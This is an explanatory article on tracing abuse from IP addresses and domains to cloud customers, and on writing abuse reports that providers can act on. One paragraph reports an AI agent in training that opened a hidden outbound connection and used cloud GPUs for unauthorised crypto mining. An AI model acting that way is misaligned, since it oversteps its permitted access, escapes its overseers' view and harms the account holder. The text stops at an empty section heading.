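# Tracing abuse reports from IP addresses and network traffic to cloud customers

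## What a trace must identify, and who can identify it

Public cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud rent out computers over the internet to anyone who opens an account. Most customers run ordinary business software, but some of the rented machines attack other people's systems by guessing passwords, sending spam, or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. The victim seldom knows whose machine is responsible and has only a log entry with an IP address in it. Tracing means getting from that entry to the customer (the person or organisation renting the resources) and to the specific computer they rented.

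In an invented example, a machine at 203.0.113.25 connects to a server at 198.51.100.7 at 14:07:32 UTC on 3 November 2026 and starts guessing passwords. The server's owner finds the attempts in a log and wants them to stop. Both addresses come from blocks reserved for use in examples (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*, 2010), so neither belongs to a real customer.

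### Addresses, ports and names

Data crosses the internet in small units called packets, each carrying two numbers called IP addresses, one for its source and one for its destination. Anyone on the internet can send packets to a public address, but a private address works only inside one network, so many networks can use the same private addresses without conflict. An instance, a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider, often has one of each, and the victim sees only the public one. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, an instance in Amazon's EC2 service receives a private address at launch, and a public address is optional.

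A computer has many connections open at once, and port numbers distinguish them. The attack in the invented case arrives on port 22, the usual port for remote logins. The source port marks the sender's end of the connection. Here it is 40112, which the sending machine picked for this connection and may never use again. The source address and port, the destination address and port, and the protocol (TCP, for a login) make up the five-tuple, which identifies a connection at a given time. The time matters because a later connection can have the same five-tuple.

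Network address translation, or NAT, rewrites addresses and ports so that several machines can use one public address. A home router does this for a household's phones and laptops. Clouds do it on a larger scale, and when traffic from several machines or customers leaves through the same public address, engineers call it shared egress. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) describes some application-hosting platforms where different customers' instances share the public address of the physical computer they run on, with a separate port for each instance.

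Some reports start from a domain instead of an IP address. A domain is a name, such as example.com, that the internet's naming system translates into an address, and its owner can point it at a different machine at any time. This is useful to people who run botnets, which are collections of malware-infected machines under one operator's control. The infected machines take orders from a command-and-control (C2) server. According to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Report 2019*, operators like to give that server its own domain because, when a hosting company shuts the server down, they can rent another, point the domain at it, and regain contact without changing anything on the infected machines.

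### Five questions in a row

A packet contains nothing that identifies a person. Some officials and engineers have wanted packets to carry something like licence plates. Clark and Landau (2011) judged this idea to be a mistake in *Untangling Attribution*. Investigators have to work from addresses, and getting from an address to a person takes several steps, with different parties holding the records for each.

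| Question | Who can answer it | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Which network announces the address? | Anyone | Public routing data |
| Which provider operates it? | Usually anyone | Public registration records and providers' own address lists |
| Which account held it at that moment? | The provider | The provider's assignment records |
| Which instance sent the traffic? | The provider, sometimes only the customer | Assignment records, NAT logs, traffic records |
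| Who controls the instance? | Often no single party | Sign-up and payment details, logs on the machine, the customer's own knowledge |

A trace depends on the source address being genuine. A sender can write a false source address into a packet, and Clark and Landau cite a 2009 experiment in which nearly a third of internet customers could have done so undetected. Replies then go to the false address, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to flood a target. But someone guessing passwords needs the replies, because the server has to answer before the login can continue. So the owner of 198.51.100.7 can be fairly confident that the attack came through 203.0.113.25.

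The network announcing an IP address is public knowledge, because networks have to announce which address ranges they can deliver to before traffic can reach them. Outside researchers routinely use this information to count abuse by network. Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) took domains and web links reported for malware, collected the addresses behind them, and looked up the network for each address. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts C2 servers in much the same way. It lists 14,952 of them for January to June 2026, with 1,017 newly seen at DigitalOcean, 335 at Amazon and 172 at Microsoft. Neither report breaks its numbers down by customer, which public data would not make possible.

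Identifying the provider is a separate question because the company that announces an address, the company that holds its registration and the company that rents out the machine need not be the same. AWS, for instance, lets customers bring their own address ranges, so a registration record can name a customer while the machine sits in Amazon's data centre. A hosting firm may also rent capacity in bulk and resell it, in which case the bigger company's records identify only the firm, not the firm's customers. An outsider with some patience can still usually trace an address to a provider.

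An outsider cannot continue the trace past that point. An account, such as an AWS account, an Azure subscription or a Google Cloud project, is the unit to which a provider ties resources, permissions and bills. The record of which account holds which address is in the control plane, the provider's internal systems for creating and tracking resources, which outsiders cannot access. Clark and Landau compare an IP address to a street address, which gives a location but not the name of whoever lives there. They add that an internet provider can supply the name from its billing records if it chooses to keep a database connecting those records to the addresses it hands out. The same condition applies to clouds. If the provider has deleted the record, or never made one, the address cannot be traced to an account, however good the victim's evidence is.

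The question must also specify a time. An ordinary public address on EC2 comes from Amazon's pool and doesn't belong to the customer's account. When the instance stops, the address returns to the pool, and the instance gets a different one when it starts again. *Cloud Watching* (2023) describes the result as randomly assigned, recycled address space, in which a service may inherit an address from a predecessor with a very different reputation. Whoever holds 203.0.113.25 on 4 November could have had nothing to do with the events of the day before. In its *Abuse notice FAQs*, AWS tells customers that it decides who is responsible from several factors, including the IP address active when the reported activity occurred.

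Even knowing the account for certain isn't enough to identify the instance. AWS also offers fixed addresses, called Elastic IPs, that a customer can keep for as long as needed. AWS's *Elastic IP address concepts and rules* explains that such an address serves one instance at a time, but the customer can move it to another. The address may therefore have moved between instances on 3 November while staying with the same account all day.

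Shared egress makes the instance even harder to find. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) was published just after the world's central stock of unallocated IPv4 addresses (the older and still common kind) ran out. It notes that an external address had been enough to identify a subscriber until providers began putting many customers behind one address, and it recommends that servers also record the source port and a time accurate to the second. The precise time matters because some NAT equipment reassigns a port to another user almost immediately. A provider that has the five-tuple and the time can compare them with its translation logs or with flow records, which list each connection's addresses, ports, times and volume but not its content.

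Sometimes the provider correctly identifies a host but not the virtual machine responsible for the abuse. Broadcom sells a version of its VMware software that runs on rented Amazon hardware, and Broadcom's *[VMC] "Your Amazon EC2 Abuse Report" Email from VMware support* explains a sample notice to customers. The notice gives an AWS account, which VMware holds on the customer's behalf, and an instance ID, which belongs to the host running the gateway for all outgoing traffic. Amazon's records can't show which virtual machine behind the gateway sent the abusive traffic, so someone with access to the VMware environment has to find it.

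A victim who reports the attack doesn't normally learn any of these answers. The report goes to the provider's abuse desk, the team that handles complaints about misuse of its network. At AWS, that team writes back once it has resolved the matter, but AWS says in its *Abuse reporting FAQs* that it doesn't disclose customer information to people who report abuse. Elsewhere, AWS allows for sharing with the permission of whoever controls the resource, and it directs government authorities to a separate procedure for requesting customer information. The server's owner in the invented case can therefore get the attack stopped without finding out who rented the machine.

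### Who controls the instance

The last question, who has control, concerns people (or occasionally software). Accounts and instances are entries in a provider's records, so good enough records can identify both, but they may not show who has control or may be wrong about it. Clark and Landau quote an FBI agent as saying, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person."

How much that matters depends on the purpose. Clark and Landau point out that stopping an attack in progress requires identifying only the attacking machines, and that the name of the person behind them is needed only later, to bring that person to justice. A provider could cut off the instance behind 203.0.113.25 within minutes of finding it and identify the person responsible later. But what the provider should do next, and to whom, depends on whether the account belongs to the attacker.

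Spamhaus calls it a fraudulent sign-up when a criminal rents a server under a fake or stolen identity solely to host a C2 server. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Report 2017* classes 68% of the C2 servers Spamhaus found that year as fraudulent sign-ups. Spamhaus put the share at 61% in 2018 and 77% in 2019. Closing such an account harms no honest customer, but a trace that succeeds at every link can still end in the name of someone who doesn't exist or whose identity was stolen.

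Those percentages shouldn't be applied to the invented case, because they describe C2 servers at hosting companies of every sort, including some that knowingly serve criminals. An operator wants a C2 server to be dependable and will pay for one. Password guessing doesn't require that dependability, so it can run on any machine that someone has broken into.

An account is compromised when its rightful holder has lost control of some or all of it. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* explains that a customer's instance can become a source of abuse, such as repeated password guessing, when an intruder gets in or when the customer has left access too open or software unpatched. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers a sample of incidents on Google's platform in the second half of 2025. Intruders entered through flaws in third-party software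 in 44.5% of them and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that 5% of the cloud-related cases it handled in the same period involved hijacked infrastructure that was then used to attack others. That figure may understate how often this happens, because password guessing from a forgotten test server may never be investigated. Most of Mandiant's cases were about stolen data, which a company notices and pays to have investigated.

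How much control the customer has lost affects how useful the provider's records are. An intruder who has broken into one instance controls only that instance, and the customer can isolate it. An intruder who holds the account's credentials can do whatever the customer can, which may include starting new instances. Google Cloud describes an attacker who got into a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. If an intruder like that starts an instance, the control plane correctly records that the customer's account started it, which leads a trace to the victim.

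The instance may also be only the last in a series of machines the attacker used. Clark and Landau describe an attacker at computer A who breaks into B, uses B to break into C, and attacks D from there. To D, the attack appears to come from C. They write that identifying the owner of B or C helps little, because the attacker only passed through those machines, and that tracing the attack back to A requires finding out at each machine which address had connected to it. If 203.0.113.25 belongs to a machine like C, even a fully correct answer from the provider only allows another trace to begin, quite possibly at another provider in another country. Spamhaus has seen botnet operators set up such relays deliberately, using some infected machines to pass messages between the others and the real C2 server.

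Abuse can also come from an account that nobody has broken into and whose holder has attacked no one. A business may run a website builder, a VPN or a code-testing service on rented instances, and one of its users may be the one guessing passwords. AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users do, but it has no list of those users, while the business has one or should have. Complaints therefore follow the contracts, going from the victim to the provider, then to the business, and then to the user.

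The party in control may be an AI agent rather than a person. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, March 2026) describes a research team affiliated with Alibaba that was training an AI agent called ROME when security alarms went off. The team first took the alerts for a misconfigured firewall or a break-in, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The alerts kept recurring with no clear pattern. The researchers saw that the odd traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code only after they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own training records. The agent had once opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud instance to an outside address. The account was genuine and no intruder had used it, and only the customer had the records that identified the agent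 as the source.

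## Finding the provider behind an address or domain

The owner of 198.51.100.7 knows that the password guessing came from 203.0.113.25 and needs to find out which company to complain to. That address is reserved for examples, so suppose that a cloud provider uses it. Anyone can check three public sources: registration records, routing data, and the address lists that the big cloud providers publish. These usually agree, but they sometimes differ, partly because cloud customers can bring their own addresses.

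### Registration records

Five regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses, and each runs a public directory of who holds them. WHOIS, the older way to query a directory, returns plain text. RDAP, the Registration Data Access Protocol, dates from 2015 and returns the same information in a fixed format that programs can read. RDAP is replacing WHOIS, at least for domain names. According to the IETF's *The current state of RDAP* (2026), most operators of generic domain endings, and all the registrars that sell names under them, have been free to drop WHOIS since 28 January 2025. From January to August 2025, monthly WHOIS queries for these names fell from about 122 billion to 49 billion, while RDAP queries rose from about 7 billion to 65 billion.

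For an IP address, either lookup returns the block that contains it, the organisation holding the block, and contacts for various roles, ideally including one for abuse. M3AAWG's *WHOIS and RDAP* (2026), a summary from an industry group that fights online abuse, warns that an address record usually identifies the provider and not the individual customer. The server's owner only needs the provider here, so the bigger problem is that the data may be inaccurate or incomplete, which the summary also warns about. When companies merge or sell address blocks without updating the record, a complaint can go to a business that gave up the address years ago.

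A provider can also assign part of its block to someone else, often a reseller, and register the smaller block in their name. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) puts the hosting reseller ahead of the hosting provider in the order of companies that should deal with harmful content. So a reporter can complain to the reseller first, but if the reseller does nothing, the reporter needs to find the larger block and the company that holds it.

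WHOIS and RDAP can give different contacts for the same IP address. Ipregistry's *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job* gives the example of a home internet address at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom. RDAP returned a record with administrative and technical contacts but none for abuse, while WHOIS returned a working abuse contact from the record for a larger block. Ipregistry found another mismatch for a Tencent Cloud block and attributed it to a bug. Trying both protocols is worthwhile, though even the right mailbox may go unread.

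### Routing data and customers' own addresses

The internet is made up of separately run networks, and each one that exchanges routes with others has an autonomous system number (ASN). Looking up an IP address in public routing data returns the ASN of the network announcing it. For an ordinary cloud address, that ASN belongs to the provider.

A company that owns an address range can have a cloud provider announce it, which saves its business partners from changing their firewall rules. On Azure, according to Microsoft, the customer keeps ownership of the range, so the registration record still shows the customer's name. But Microsoft announces the range under its own ASN, 8075, so the routing data is a better guide to where the machine is.

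On AWS, routing data can also point to the customer. AWS's *Tutorial* explains how a customer with an ASN can have AWS announce the range under that number instead of Amazon's. Both lookups then return the customer's details. The customer can switch back to Amazon's ASN at any time, and to its own once an hour, so a routing lookup made the next day may not show which ASN was in use at 14:07:32. Public archives of old routing announcements can help establish that.

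| Address in use | Registered holder | ASN in routing data | Where the provider lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EC2 address | Amazon | Amazon's | AWS address list |
| Customer's range on AWS | Customer | Amazon's | Not on the AWS list |
| Customer's range and ASN on AWS | Customer | Customer's | Not on the AWS list |
| Customer's range on Azure | Customer | Microsoft's | Microsoft's page of address locations |

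There are still ways to spot the third case. Before AWS accepts a range, it has the customer put a certificate in the range's public registration record. A certificate there suggests that the range has moved to a cloud, though a customer who later leaves may forget to remove it. The full route also lists the networks along the way, and Amazon's ASN should appear just before the customer's.

Failing to identify the cloud provider isn't always serious. A complaint sent to the registered holder reaches the customer directly, and an honest customer whose machine was broken into can fix it. But if the customer is the attacker or never answers, the complainant needs to know that there is a cloud provider to contact.

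### The clouds' own address lists

AWS, Microsoft and Google publish files of the address ranges they use, partly so that customers can set firewall rules. Each entry in AWS's file gives a range, a region and a service. If 203.0.113.25 fell in a range labeled "EC2" and "us-east-1", it would belong to Amazon's machine-rental service in Northern Virginia.

The EC2 label alone doesn't prove that a customer rented the machine. Some of Amazon's other services run on EC2, and the file lists their ranges under both EC2 and the other service. For example, AWS explains that only S3, its storage service, uses the ranges listed under both EC2 and S3. An investigator looking for rented machines should therefore take the EC2 ranges and remove any that also appear under another service.

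A match is good evidence that Amazon operates the address, but the lack of one proves little because AWS doesn't list the ranges of every service and leaves out ranges that customers bring to AWS. The file also lists only current ranges. AWS advises anyone who wants a history to save each version, so a person investigating the November attack the following spring would need a copy saved in November.

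Microsoft updates its file of Azure IP ranges every week. *Azure IP Ranges and Service Tags* (2026) says Azure won't use a new range for at least a week after listing it, so a current copy should list new ranges before they come into use. The version of 31 August 2026 covers only IPv4, so it can't be used to look up IPv6 addresses.

Google lists IP addresses in two files that are easy to confuse. According to Google Cloud's *Outbound IP addresses for App Engine services*, goog.json lists addresses that Google owns, while cloud.json lists the ranges available to customers' cloud resources. An address that appears only in goog.json may belong to one of Google's own services rather than to a customer.

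### Starting from a domain

Sometimes the victim has a domain instead of an address, as when a company finds that an infected laptop has been contacting one. Before any of these lookups will work, the company has to find the address the domain had at the time of contact. If the laptop made contact on 3 November and the company looks the domain up a week later, the operator may already have moved to another provider. A complaint based on the new address would then go to a provider that had nothing to do with the original contact.

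The company's own logs of domain lookups are the best evidence, if it keeps them. Otherwise it can use a passive DNS database, which stores past answers from the domain name system with their dates. Even large databases have gaps. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) used a large one to study 1.52 million domains that were first seen between January and May 2026 and flagged by at least five security scanners. The database had no address for 11.9% of them. Old records matter all the more because many of these domains are new. Among those that attackers had apparently registered themselves, scanners caught 29.9% within a week of registration.

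Even an address that is correct for the time in question may not belong to the machine that holds the content. Many websites sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that takes visitors' requests, passes them to the real server and sends back the replies. The domain points to the proxy, so visitors never see the real server's address. Cloudflare, the best-known provider, uses its proxies to absorb attacks and to speed up websites by keeping copies of pages close to visitors.

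Mashood and Nabeel found two IPv4 addresses that each fronted more than 230,000 attack domains. Eight of the ten most-used addresses belonged to Cloudflare. Cloudflare often gives a site two addresses at once, so the two groups of domains may overlap a good deal and total well under 460,000. An address shared by so many attack domains is nearly useless for telling one from another, and blocking it would also cut off any ordinary websites that use it.

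Cloudflare's size explains some of this. About 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to Cloudflare's *Innovating to address streaming abuse*. But Mashood and Nabeel counted 587,784 attack domains that pointed to Cloudflare, about 43% of those created by attackers, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. They think attackers prefer well-regarded networks because defenders are less likely to block them. They also counted 218,808 attack domains on Amazon's network. They describe all these domains as "hosted" on the networks, which is misleading for a proxy because the real servers could be anywhere.

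Cloudflare knows the real server's address for a site that it only relays, because it has to send visitors' requests there. According to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, it forwards a complaint about such a site to the site's operator and to the company hosting the site, and gives the host the real server's address. Depending on the complaint, it may also send the reporter details for following up. For some kinds of complaint, the reporter can ask Cloudflare not to tell the operator, which seems wise if the operator is likely to be the criminal. Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* describes slightly different routing, in which reports go to the customer's abuse contact, and to the host if the customer hasn't supplied a contact or doesn't monitor it.

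Cloudflare can also act itself by putting a warning page in front of a phishing or malware site. Its *Transparency Report H2 2025* counts 427,125 such actions in six months on domains that Cloudflare neither hosted nor registered. The warning protects visitors, but the real server keeps running, and its operator can take the site off Cloudflare and continue operating it.

A domain registered for crime calls for complaints to both the hosting provider and the registrar that sold the name. Bayer and colleagues argue that acting against only the hosting or only the domain leaves part of the attacker's setup working. They advise against suspending the domain when an intruder has broken into a legitimate website, because suspension harms the site's owner and visitors. They estimate that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of malware-distribution domains in the second quarter of 2021 belonged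 to such compromised sites. Tom Scholl, an AWS vice president and engineer, said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that AWS uses decoy systems that attract attacks to find C2 servers and their domains, then notifies both the hosting providers and the registrars.

None of this affects the login attack in the invented case. A reverse proxy hides a server that receives connections, but the machine behind 203.0.113.25 started the connection itself.

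### Forged source addresses

Everything so far assumes that the address in the log is genuine. For the login attack it probably is, because a password guesser needs the server's replies, and a TCP connection is hard to open without them. The server answers the sender's first packet with a number that should be unpredictable, one of about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities. The connection opens only if the sender's next packet contains that number plus one. A sender who forged the address won't see the number and has to guess it.

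A completed TCP connection is good evidence, though not quite proof, that whoever made it could receive traffic at that address. An attacker who controls a router along the way, or who tricks other networks into sending them the address's traffic, could also collect the replies, but few people would go to that trouble to guess passwords.

The log has to show that the connection was completed. A failed login shows this, because the server doesn't prompt for a password until the connection is open. A firewall that blocks port 22 may record only the first packet, and the sender could have forged that packet's source address.

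UDP, the protocol behind most domain lookups, has no opening exchange, and a server may act on the first packet it receives. A single UDP packet is therefore poor evidence of who sent it. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to thousands of open servers with the victim's address in the source field, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The addresses in the victim's log are genuine, but they belong to the servers that replied. Those servers' logs show the victim's address as the source of the requests, so a server owner who complains to the victim's provider is reporting the wrong party.

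### Following forged traffic back

Packets with a forged source address still have to enter each network through a real connection. Routers can record that connection in flow records, often in a format called NetFlow, so a network can find out which neighbour passed it the traffic. In the NANOG mailing-list thread *Reaching out to Sony NOC, resolving DDoS Issues* (2020), the network-security engineer Roland Dobbins explained that operators with the right details can check where the traffic entered. If enough of them do so, the trace reaches the network where the traffic began, or at least one close by.

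AWS works this way with its peers, the networks it connects to directly. Scholl says the effort began around 2020, when a few engineers decided to pursue the sources of attacks instead of only blocking them. When AWS sees forged packets coming in from a peer, it asks the peer to search its flow records for where they entered its network. If they came from another network, that network has to do the same, and so on back to the one whose customer is sending them. That network can then filter the traffic. AWS has so many connections that it can often see where bad traffic comes in, and Scholl told SecurityWeek that it shares this detail with the other networks.

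Much of the work is persuading other networks to help. Scholl says AWS has had to explain spoofing to some networks with pictures, and to assure them that it knows the address isn't theirs. If a peer is hard to deal with, AWS sometimes goes to that network's other peers or to the company that sells it internet access. Some networks have already stopped the traffic by the time AWS writes. But one network that ignores the request can hold up the whole trace, and attackers may send traffic from several networks at once, each needing its own trace.

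A network can also look for the source of forged traffic without waiting for a complaint. A presentation at NANOG (2024) described how one backbone provider, a company that carries traffic for other networks, does this. The provider watches for sudden rises in packets from a customer to the UDP ports that reflection attacks use. It then checks whether the source addresses on those packets belong behind that customer's connection. If they don't, the customer is either forging them or passing on packets that someone else forged.

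The search may involve only a few providers. Labovitz (2021), in *Tracing Volumetric DDoS to its Booter / IPHM Origins*, found that most attack traffic with forged addresses started at fewer than 50 hosting companies and regional internet providers. He called the results preliminary, and they are now five years old, but they fit Scholl's experience. Scholl says that home broadband networks generally block forged addresses by default, while some firms that rent out dedicated servers don't. Other firms block them but lift the restriction when a customer asks for "IP header modification", a request that Scholl suggests they should treat with more suspicion.

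*BGPeek-a-Boo*, by Krupp and Rossow, proposes a way to trace forged requests without relying on other networks' goodwill, by changing the routes to a server that receives them. If the requests stop when a particular network loses its route to the server, they were probably passing through that network. This can narrow down where the traffic comes from, but only the network at the origin can stop it there and identify the customer. Because the source address is forged, the operator of that network has to work out which of its own machines was connected at the point where the packets first entered the network.

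## Writing a report that the provider can trace

Once the lookups have identified the provider, the server's owner, who lives in New York, writes to its abuse desk on the evening of the attack:

> 203.0.113.25 tried to hack my server on 11/3 at 9:07. Please stop it.

All of this is true, because 9:07 in New York was 14:07 UTC. But the abuse desk doesn't know where the owner lives, and a European reader may take 11/3 for 11 March. Even a reader who gets the date right doesn't know the time zone, and Google's abuse form offers 38 of them, from UTC−12 to UTC+14. Depending on the zone, 9:07 on 3 November could be as early as 19:07 UTC the day before or as late as 21:07 UTC the same day, a range of 26 hours.

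That does no harm if one account held the address throughout, but otherwise the provider may blame the wrong customer. The owner also left out the target's address, so the provider can't search its traffic records for the connection. It could write back and ask, but that takes time.

Leaving out the time altogether would be worse. AbuseIPDB runs a public database of addresses reported for attacks. According to its *Reporting Policy*, it assumes that an attack without a timestamp happened when the report came in. An abuse desk that made the same assumption here would look up who held the address in the evening, about half a day too late.

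### What the providers ask for

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all take reports through web forms. Microsoft also has an API that lets a reporter's software submit reports directly. The table includes fields from the first version of that API, which Microsoft has since replaced.

| Field | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft | What the provider needs it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Yes | Required | Yes | Finding the account |
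| Date and time | Yes | Required, to the minute | Yes | Finding who held the address then |
| Time zone | Yes | Required | First API | Matching the time to its own records |
| Source port | Yes | No field | First API | Separating machines that share an address |
| Target address and port | Yes | Optional | First API | Finding the connection in traffic records |
| Type of abuse | Yes | Required | Yes | Deciding who handles the report, and how urgently |
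| Log extracts | Yes | Optional | File or free text | Checking that the abuse happened |

AWS has the most complete list of what to report, including log extracts that show how intense the activity was and how long it lasted. A shorter set of AWS instructions mentions only the target address, a timestamp with its time zone, and log samples. Someone who follows the shorter set may leave out the source port unless the logs include it.

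Google calls the source address, timestamp and time zone "critical", and points out that its customers can launch virtual machines on demand. Its abuse report form has no field for the source port and takes the time only in hours and minutes, so reporters have to put the port and the seconds in the optional box for logs. A reporter who fills in only the required fields will probably give Google enough to find the account, but not enough to tell apart machines behind a shared address.

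On Microsoft's portal, the reporter first chooses a category. For the login attack, the "IP Address - Brute Force" category in Microsoft's *Abuse Report* fits, since it covers trial-and-error attacks. The reporter then enters the address, date and time, and can add free text and attach a file. The schema of the first API, Microsoft's *MSRC Engage API*, had separate fields for both ports, a time to the second and an offset from UTC. Anyone writing software for the current version should check which of these fields remain.

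An abuse-reporting API, which AWS does not offer, can also catch mistakes. Microsoft's *New and Improved Report Abuse Portal and API!* describes automatic checks that return an error if, for example, the date is in the wrong format. The reporter can correct it at once, whereas someone who emails an ambiguous date may never learn of the problem.

The three companies also differ on reports about many addresses. AWS asks for an email with a CSV file (a plain-text table) that lists each incident's address, date, time and log lines. The date must be in the international year-month-day order, which would have prevented the confusion over 11/3. Microsoft accepts up to ten addresses per form for the same type of abuse, and any number through its API. Google says on its general cloud form that a separate submission for each address is more helpful. After an attack from 500 addresses, a victim might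 send one email to AWS, 50 forms to Microsoft (or one API request), and 500 forms to Google.

### The same attack, reported well

A report with everything in the table could look like this:

```
Type:      Password guessing over SSH (remote login)
Source:    203.0.113.25, port 40112
Target:    198.51.100.7, port 22
Protocol:  TCP
Time:      2026-11-03 14:07:32 UTC
Log:       2026-11-03T14:07:32Z sshd: Failed password for root
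           from 203.0.113.25 port 40112 ssh2
```

The first lines give the full five-tuple and the time. The log entry is also evidence that the connection was completed. A real report should include more entries from the same attack, because one failed login could be a typing mistake.

The log entry doesn't include the target's address, so the owner had to add it. This is harder for someone who looks after many machines. In *Re*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Hammett (2020) complained that some abuse desks wanted his own address in the log, although many of the devices he watched had more than one address.

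The owner should also consider that the customer may read the report, and that the customer may be the attacker. The notice AWS sends its customer contains the original complaint, possibly with the log extracts. Google keeps the reporter's name and email address private but may forward the rest. An unedited log reveals which login names exist, because OpenSSH, the usual SSH server program, writes "invalid user" beside those that don't. The owner can safely blank out the names but should leave the addresses, ports and times unchanged.

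### Recording the port and the time

A report can include the source port only if the server recorded it. RFC 6302, by Durand and colleagues, recommends that people who run servers log the source port and a time accurate to the second, with the clock set from a traceable source such as the Network Time Protocol. A server that uses several protocols or ports should also log which of them each connection used. RFC 6302 recommends UTC over local time with an offset because the offset can get lost as a report passes from one person to another. After 15 years, RFC Editor's *BCP 162* still lists these recommendations as best current practice.

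O'Reilly (2018), in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, is less strict about clocks. Some servers can't use an outside time source, for security or other reasons. O'Reilly argues that a consistently wrong clock is good enough, because investigators can correct for the error. They can do this as long as somebody measures the error before resetting the clock.

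The port is more often missing. O'Reilly checked the documentation of 16 common server programs and found that 13 could record the source port, 11 of them without much more detailed logging. Only OpenSSH did so by default. The widely used web servers Apache and nginx could both record the port but left it out of their standard log formats. If the attacker had targeted a website on the same machine instead of the remote login, the owner of 198.51.100.7 might not have had the port to report. These findings are from 2018, and some defaults may have changed since.

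O'Reilly thinks that many operators don't log the port because they don't know why they would need it. Storage isn't an obstacle, since a port adds about six bytes to a log entry. Changing a standard format can also break log-analysis software, so he suggests writing connection details to a separate log. On Apache or nginx, a one-line configuration change adds the port, but it can't recover the ports of past connections.

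Some servers record the wrong port because they sit behind a load balancer, which large websites often use to spread visitors among their servers. The load balancer accepts the visitor's connection and opens its own connection to a server, which logs the load balancer's port. The attacker's provider can't use that port. The load balancer can log the original port itself or pass it along with each web request. O'Reilly warns that logging every connection at the load balancer could produce far too much data during a flooding attack.

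He also argues that recording a port adds no obvious privacy risk, because servers already record addresses. That conclusion seems hasty for shared addresses, where the port is useful because it can help single out one user.

### Formats that software can read

A large abuse desk can't have people read every report closely, so engineers have designed formats that software can process. *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defined the Abuse Reporting Format, or ARF. An ARF report is an email in three parts: an explanation for people, a set of labelled fields for software, and a copy of the offending message or at least its headers. The recipient should rely most on the copied message and least on the explanation.

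The Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) originally had no field for the source port, and its fields for the source address and time are optional. *Source Ports in Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) Reports* (Clayton and Kucherawy, 2012) added a port field a year after RFC 6302 explained why it was necessary. But ARF is for complaints about email, and its designers advise against using it for anything else. The third part of an ARF report is for the offending message, which the victim of a login attack doesn't have.

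X-ARF, now called XARF, extends the idea to other kinds of abuse. Abusix, which sells software to abuse desks and promotes the format, recommends it for reporting login attacks detected with Fail2Ban, a free program. Version 4 has a report type for login attacks, according to the code in docs.rs' *xarf-rs 0.1.4*, a library for handling XARF reports. The previous release, docs.rs' *xarf-rs 0.1.3*, requires a timestamp but only recommends a source port. A valid XARF report can therefore lack the source port, which a provider needs to tell apart customers who share an IP address.

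Machine-readable reports must be formatted correctly, because software that receives a malformed ARF report should ignore or reject it. The *CPH Guide to Abuse Reporting* (2021), from ICANN's Contracted Parties House, which represents domain registries and registrars, asks reporters to follow such formats strictly. It also asks them to put all abuse on one domain in a single report, and warns that registrars' spam filters may block a series of similar reports.

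### Getting the report delivered

Even a well-written report may not reach the provider. In 2018 the malware-tracking project abuse.ch began automatically emailing hosting companies about links that spread malware. Its *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018), which also timed the responses, describes how often delivery failed. Many messages bounced because the abuse address in the public registration record didn't exist, and other mailboxes were full. Some companies had put a spam filter on the abuse mailbox, which rejected reports because they contained the link being reported.

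Other companies accepted email only from their own customers, or asked the sender to click a link to confirm their address. A few required a web form. Some large companies, including Google Cloud, replied under a new subject line, so abuse.ch couldn't tell which of its hundreds of reports the reply concerned. A person with one complaint can get past most of these obstacles, but an automated system usually can't.

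That was eight years ago, and newer evidence is incomplete. AWS now gives each report a case number, which should make it possible to match replies to reports. It still accepts email but says its form is faster. In its general abuse record at ARIN, the North American address registry, Google recommends web pages for complaints but also lists an email address. In a separate record for Google Cloud's abuse contact, ARIN notes that the contact hasn't answered its checks since April 2022. Google may still read mail sent there, but its form looks like the safer choice.

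Forms suit a single victim better than someone who reports abuse in bulk. jordipalet (2021), who was sending 1,000 to 1,500 automated reports a day, wrote that he couldn't handle even 1% of them through forms. Hammett made the same complaint a year earlier and added that one network wanted times in GMT and another in its own local time.

Forms and APIs can also fail. *Api microsoft errors* (Hall, 2024), posted in October 2024, reports that Microsoft's abuse API had returned a "not found" error for two days. Microsoft's current API has a newer version number and address, so Microsoft may have retired the old one. In *504 error while trying to submit abuse form!*, posted later that month, Perez (2024) described being unable to submit Microsoft's web form while under attack from Microsoft's addresses. Two posts can't show how common such failures are, but they are a good reason to keep a copy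 of the report and have a second way to send it.

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines records that Dutch investigators seized in 2020 from a hosting company with a reputation for tolerating abuse. One of the company's mailboxes had sent 38,439 automatic replies telling CyberTip, which reports child sexual abuse material, to stop emailing and use a takedown tool. Of about 1.55 million tickets that looked like abuse reports, 18% were spam, newsletters or failed deliveries, which helps explain why companies filter their mail.

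The company received about 1.3 million real reports over nine years. About 87% contained one of its IPv4 addresses, and the researchers could link 99.7% of those to a client. Most reports therefore contained enough information to identify a client, at least at a company that mainly rented out whole servers. But the researchers looked up who held each address when the report arrived, not when the abuse happened. If an address had been reassigned in between, they would have linked the report to the wrong client.

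## Looking up the account and instance inside the provider

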